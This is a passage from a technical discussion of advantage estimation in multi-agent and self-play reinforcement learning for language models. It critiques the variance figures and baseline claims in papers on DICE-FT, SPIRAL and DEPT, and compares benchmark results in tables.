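$Q_i$ and $V_i$ come from agent $i$'s critics, and the weight $w_i$ comes from a mixing function like the one in QMIX. The group term compares a response's return with the mean and standard deviation of the other returns in the group. Leaving out the response's own return removes the bias that GRPO had in the Morning Game. However, if the other returns are all equal, their standard deviation is zero, and only a small constant in the formula keeps the advantage finite. A single success among failures could then have a huge effect on the update.

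The group term is a second learning signal based on sampled returns, although Xie and colleagues say it serves only to reduce variance. When multiplied by $\nabla \log \pi$, it averages to a multiple of the true gradient, whereas a term that only reduced variance, such as a baseline, would average to zero. The group term can partly make up for a critic that is wrong, but it can add noise when the critic is accurate.

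They also measured how much the gradient estimates varied with group size in a text version of Hanabi. If the responses are independent, the standard deviation of their average should fall as $1/\sqrt G$:

| Group size $G$ | Reported relative standard deviation | Expected from the first figure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The reported figures halve each time the group doubles, so they fall as $1/G$. The paper calls this consistent with $1/\sqrt G$ in one place and with a variance that falls as $1/G$ in another. Under either description, the figures should match those in the last column. On the maths benchmark MATH-500, the reported figure also halves, from 0.23 to 0.11, when the group grows from 4 to 8. The baseline becomes more accurate in larger groups, but that would lower the expected figures only to about 0.16 and 0.11. Perhaps the reported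 numbers are mislabelled variances. The standard deviations would then be 0.49, 0.35 and 0.24, and the estimates would be much noisier than the paper suggests.

DICE-FT scored 8.5 percentage points higher on average than the best comparable fine-tuned team across six reasoning and planning benchmarks. But a version that left the language models unchanged and trained only a small network to control their prompts did slightly better on all six. The critics and the group term were never removed separately in the experiments, so the results don't show which estimator was responsible for the gains.

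### Self-play and role-specific baselines

A single model can also act as both players in a competitive game. SPIRAL, a 2025 system that *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes, trains a model in this way on zero-sum games, and the training also improved its results in mathematical reasoning. SPIRAL uses role-conditioned advantage estimation, which keeps a separate baseline $b_p$ for each role $p$, based on the average return in that role:

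$$A_p = R_p - b_p$$

A separate baseline for each role makes sense because many games favour one side. Suppose the first player wins 80 per cent of games, with a return of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The average return is +0.6 for the first player and −0.6 for the second, so a baseline shared by both roles would be 0.

A shared baseline like this doesn't bias the gradient if it is constant, because it doesn't depend on the model's response in either role. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is therefore wrong about constant baselines when it says that such a shared baseline leads to "biased gradients". The baseline of 0 is too low for the first player and too high for the second, but this only adds noise. The mean squared advantage is 1 with the shared baseline, about 56 per cent larger than the 0.64 with separate ones. Bias would need another step, such as dividing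 by the group's standard deviation or by the length of the response.

The noise may still do serious damage. With the shared baseline, four out of five games push the second player away from whatever it just did, and these updates cancel out only over many games. According to Wang and colleagues, SPIRAL introduced the separate baselines to prevent "thinking collapse", in which the model stops writing out its reasoning before it acts. An ablation that removes them can show that they prevent this failure, but not that the shared baseline was biased.

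Wang and colleagues' own method, DEPT, deliberately uses a biased baseline. They noticed that in negotiation and other language games, self-play often reached a point where nearly every game ended the same way, which left almost no learning signal. When DEPT detects this, it uses a high baseline for games with the usual outcome and a low one for all others. This baseline is biased because it depends on the outcome, which in turn depends on the player's own actions. For example, if nearly all games end in a draw and the two baselines are 0.6 and −0.6, a draw gets an advantage of about −0.6 and a loss about −0.4. The model then learns to prefer losing to drawing, at least until the outcomes become more varied.

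With a model of 4 billion parameters, average scores against three stronger language models were:

| Method | Don't Say It | Negotiation | Two Dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.0 | 19.2 | 27.9 |
| SPIRAL | 45.9 | 16.8 | 27.7 |
| DEPT | 56.7 | 32.4 | 34.1 |

DEPT did best in all three games. Its biased updates made the model try strategies it had stopped using, which an accurate gradient estimate from near-identical games could not have done.
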